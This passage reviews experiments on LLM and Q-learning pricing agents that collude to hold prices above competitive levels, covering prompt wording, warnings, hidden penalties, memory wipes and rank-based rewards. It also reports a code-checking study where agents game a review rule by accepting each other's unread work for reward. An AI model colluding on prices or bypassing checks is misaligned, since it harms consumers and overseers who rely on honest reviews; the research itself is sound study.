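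Mixing models didn't clearly reduce profits overall. The profit index averaged 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in same-model markets, a difference small enough to be chance. Which models were present mattered more. Gemini always started at the highest price, and both Gemini and Claude largely stopped adjusting after about 30 periods, so markets with Gemini tended to settle higher. Claude started at 2.50, and when its rival was DeepSeek, the price fell further before settling. The effect of each particular mix is uncertain, though. Only the market with one seller of each model differed clearly from its average, and that result was borderline after correcting for the seven mixed markets tested.

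The sellers that kept prices high earned less than those that undercut them. When two Gemini sellers faced two DeepSeek sellers, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79, a gap that gave each DeepSeek seller about 22% more profit. After period 30, when a rival newly undercut a Gemini seller by at least a cent, Gemini lowered its price in the next period only 22% of the time, and Claude did so 18% of the time. These high prices therefore don't look like enforced collusion. However, most of the evidence comes from small cuts that the agents chose themselves, and a large forced cut might have provoked a stronger response.

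One unstable model, GPT, was usually enough to stop prices from settling across a whole market. Prices settled in 102 of 120 runs without GPT, but in only 11 of 100 runs with it. This ranking of models will soon be out of date, and larger models with more reasoning may behave differently.

Size differences within a model family mattered less in Keppo and colleagues' duopoly. A 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and a 14-billion-parameter one reached a price index of 0.67, close to the 0.73 for two of the larger models, but they took more than twice as long to settle.

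Pairing DeepSeek-R1 with a Q-learner lowered prices much more. The lowest price at the end of the run gave an index of 0.07 when the Q-learner had stopped learning and 0.24 when it was still learning. Keppo and colleagues attribute this to the difference between the two algorithms, but the change of partner could explain much of the fall. They had trained the Q-learner against another Q-learner, and Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that high prices mostly disappear even between two Q-learners when they are new to each other.

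### Prompts, warnings and penalties

A sentence in a prompt can affect an agent's prices even when it leaves the agent's profits and information unchanged, though in theory it shouldn't. Fish and colleagues' two prompts had this effect on GPT-4, and *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* repeated their experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1. Average prices ended above the competitive level in 76% of the 21 runs with the profit prompt and 29% of the 21 runs with the undercutting prompt. The effect therefore isn't limited to GPT-4, though DeepSeek's prices were generally lower.

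The replication casts doubt on the explanation that reward and punishment kept prices high. GPT-4 had followed its rival's price more closely under the profit prompt, which Fish and colleagues took as a sign of this mechanism. But DeepSeek-V3.1 followed its rival more closely under the undercutting prompt, even though that prompt produced lower prices. Its price moved by 0.165 for each unit of change in its rival's last price, compared with 0.077 under the profit prompt.

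The study then tried three remedies, with seven runs for each prompt:

- **A warning.** The prompt included a statement that the market was monitored.
- **A hidden penalty.** The experimenter reduced a seller's profit when prices stayed above the competitive level. The penalty was the chance of detection multiplied by the overcharges the seller had built up. Agents saw only their reduced profit.
- **A third seller.** In every period, this seller charged a random price centred on 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers.

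| Remedy | Price (index), profit prompt | Price (index), undercutting prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 (0.57) | 1.40 (−0.17) |
| Warning | 1.58 (0.24) | 1.45 (−0.04) |
| Hidden penalty | 1.51 (0.08) | 1.43 (−0.09) |
| Random third seller | 1.33 (−0.37) | 1.29 (−0.57) |

In the last row, an index of 0 corresponds to a price of 1.38, because the third seller makes the market more competitive. The agents charged even less than that, so they earned less than they could have. The hidden penalty brought prices close to the competitive level, though the agents' plans showed no clear awareness of it. The penalty averaged less than 5% of the sellers' profit in the final periods under the profit prompt. The ranking of the remedies is tentative because there were only seven runs per prompt. The main statistical tests also compare the two prompts under each remedy, not each remedy with the untreated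 market.

A direct instruction had a much larger effect on GPT-5-mini. When Keppo and colleagues told patient agents to avoid collusion, the average price fell from 2.31 to 1.04. At that price, each seller earns about a tenth of the competitive profit, so a shop owner would have a strong reason to delete the instruction. Such an instruction may also have no effect. *Who Leads and Who Collects* describes a study by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) in which firms chose quantities. Prohibiting collusion in the prompt didn't reduce it, but an outside enforcement mechanism did.

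### Memory and new partners

If an incentive sustains cooperation, removing the incentive should end it. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) tested this with a code-checking task rather than a pricing one. Two agents each examined a piece of code and then accepted or rejected the other's conclusion. The rules allowed an agent to accept only after reading the other's complete log, but logs ran to thousands of characters and messages were limited to 200, so following the rules meant always rejecting. But each agent earned 10 points when its verdict on the other's work was correct, which usually favoured accepting.

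"Collusion" here means that both agents accepted anyway. Cahyono tested 15 pairs from each of three models, waited until a pair had colluded twice, saved its history, and continued from that point under different conditions. The table shows the share of later rounds in which both agents accepted.

| Change after collusion had formed | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
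| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Agents told that rewards have ended | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| 10-point penalty, unexplained | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| 10-point penalty, with an explanation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Rewards ended and both memories wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Agents that had never received rewards didn't collude, so rewards were necessary to start the collusion. Once it had started, the agents' memory of past rounds kept it going even without rewards. When Cahyono deleted only part of that memory, such as the agents' private reflections, collusion usually continued.

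Cahyono also replaced one agent in each pair with a newcomer that had no memory. Without rewards, the newcomer always rejected, but the remaining agent still accepted in 56% to 99% of its verdicts, depending on the model. With rewards, the collusion often came back. Among Gemini pairs, it re-formed within five rounds in 13 of 15 runs, compared with 4 of 15 when both agents were new. GPT-6-Luna showed a similar gap, while new DeepSeek pairs colluded so readily that keeping an experienced agent made no difference. Once the agents were allowed to send complete logs, they rejected faulty work in all but 2 of 135 cases.

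These habits may not carry over to pricing. The agents lost nothing by accepting a colleague's summary once rewards had ended, but a seller that keeps its price high while a newcomer undercuts it loses money in every period. The agents had also adopted their habit because the rule was impossible to follow, and a seller that could compete isn't in that position.

Cahyono ran a small pricing experiment with GPT-6-Luna. In the three markets that reached collusive prices, the original sellers kept those prices in all 30 later periods observed, but when a new agent replaced one seller, the prices held in only 9 of 30. The new agents ended the collusion by raising prices rather than by competing. They opened near the price ceiling, above the monopoly price. The evidence is clearer for Q-learners. Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), cited by Cahyono, found that collusion between Q-learners is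 fragile against new rivals because each Q-learner's strategy is fitted to the rival it trained with.

### Rewarding rank instead of profit

An owner might tell a pricing agent to beat its competitor rather than earn as much as possible. With two sellers, this removes any gain from cooperating. The table shows the seller's profit minus its rival's in the two-price version of the test market.

| | Rival charges 1.92 | Rival charges 1.47 |
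|---|---|---|
| **Seller charges 1.92** | 0 | −0.25 |
| **Seller charges 1.47** | +0.25 | 0 |

Two sellers each score 0 whether they both charge the high price or both charge the low price. Retaliation no longer works as a threat, because a return to competition leaves the cheating seller with the same score it had under cooperation. In the trigger-strategy condition, C and N are both 0 and D is 0.25, so the critical discount factor is 0.25 / 0.25, or 1, and no seller is that patient. The result is the same if the higher profit scores 1, the lower scores 0 and a tie scores 0.5.

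With a full range of prices, the sellers compete harder than usual. Suppose both charge the ordinary competitive price of 1.47 and one cuts to 1.25. Its profit falls from 0.22 to 0.17, but its rival's falls further, to 0.13, so it comes out ahead of its rival. Under the demand formula, the new equilibrium price is p = c + m, or 1.25. Each seller then earns 0.12, about half the usual competitive profit. This argument is weaker with three or more sellers, because two of them could still cooperate to get ahead of the others.

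There is little experimental evidence on such goals. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) gave reinforcement-learning sellers two objectives instead of profit alone, and found it difficult to obtain outcomes in which every seller earned more than the competitive profit. The language-model pricing experiments discussed so far all reward an agent's own profit or money. Even the vending-machine arena, which looks like a contest, scores each agent on its own balance, so agents could gain by colluding.

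### The conditions compared

The last column rates how well the experiments establish the effect of each condition, not how large the effect is.

| Condition | Prediction | Q-learners and similar agents | Language models | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More sellers | Lower prices | Profit index 0.85 with two, 0.56 with four | Price index 0.73 with two, 1.00 with three, 0.42 with four | Moderate; results vary by market |
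| Less patience | Lower prices | Profit index 0.16 at a discount factor of 0.35 | Competitive or lower when both ignore the future | Moderate |
| Hidden rival prices | Lower prices | High prices can survive | Lower between matching agents, unreliable between different designs | Moderate |
| Booms that sellers can see | Lower prices in booms | Prices fall close to the competitive level | High prices survive random variation in demand | Weak |
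| Different models or algorithms | Harder to coordinate | Usually competitive | Depends on which models are present | Moderate |
| Wording of the prompt | No effect | Not applicable | Large effect with GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3.1 | Strong |
| Penalty for high prices | Lower prices | Not compared here | Close to the competitive price | Weak; seven runs per prompt |
| New partner | Depends on the partner's strategy | High prices mostly disappear | Habits persist in checking work; unclear in pricing | Strong for Q-learners, weak for language models |
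| Messages between sellers | Easier to agree, still tempting to cheat | Not applicable | Quick agreements, some of them broken | Moderate |
| Known last period | No cooperation | Not compared here | Some models defect only at the end, others never do | Moderate, but from the prisoner's dilemma |
| Reward for rank, two sellers | No gain from cooperating | Shared high profits are rare with a second objective | Not tested in these experiments | Weak |
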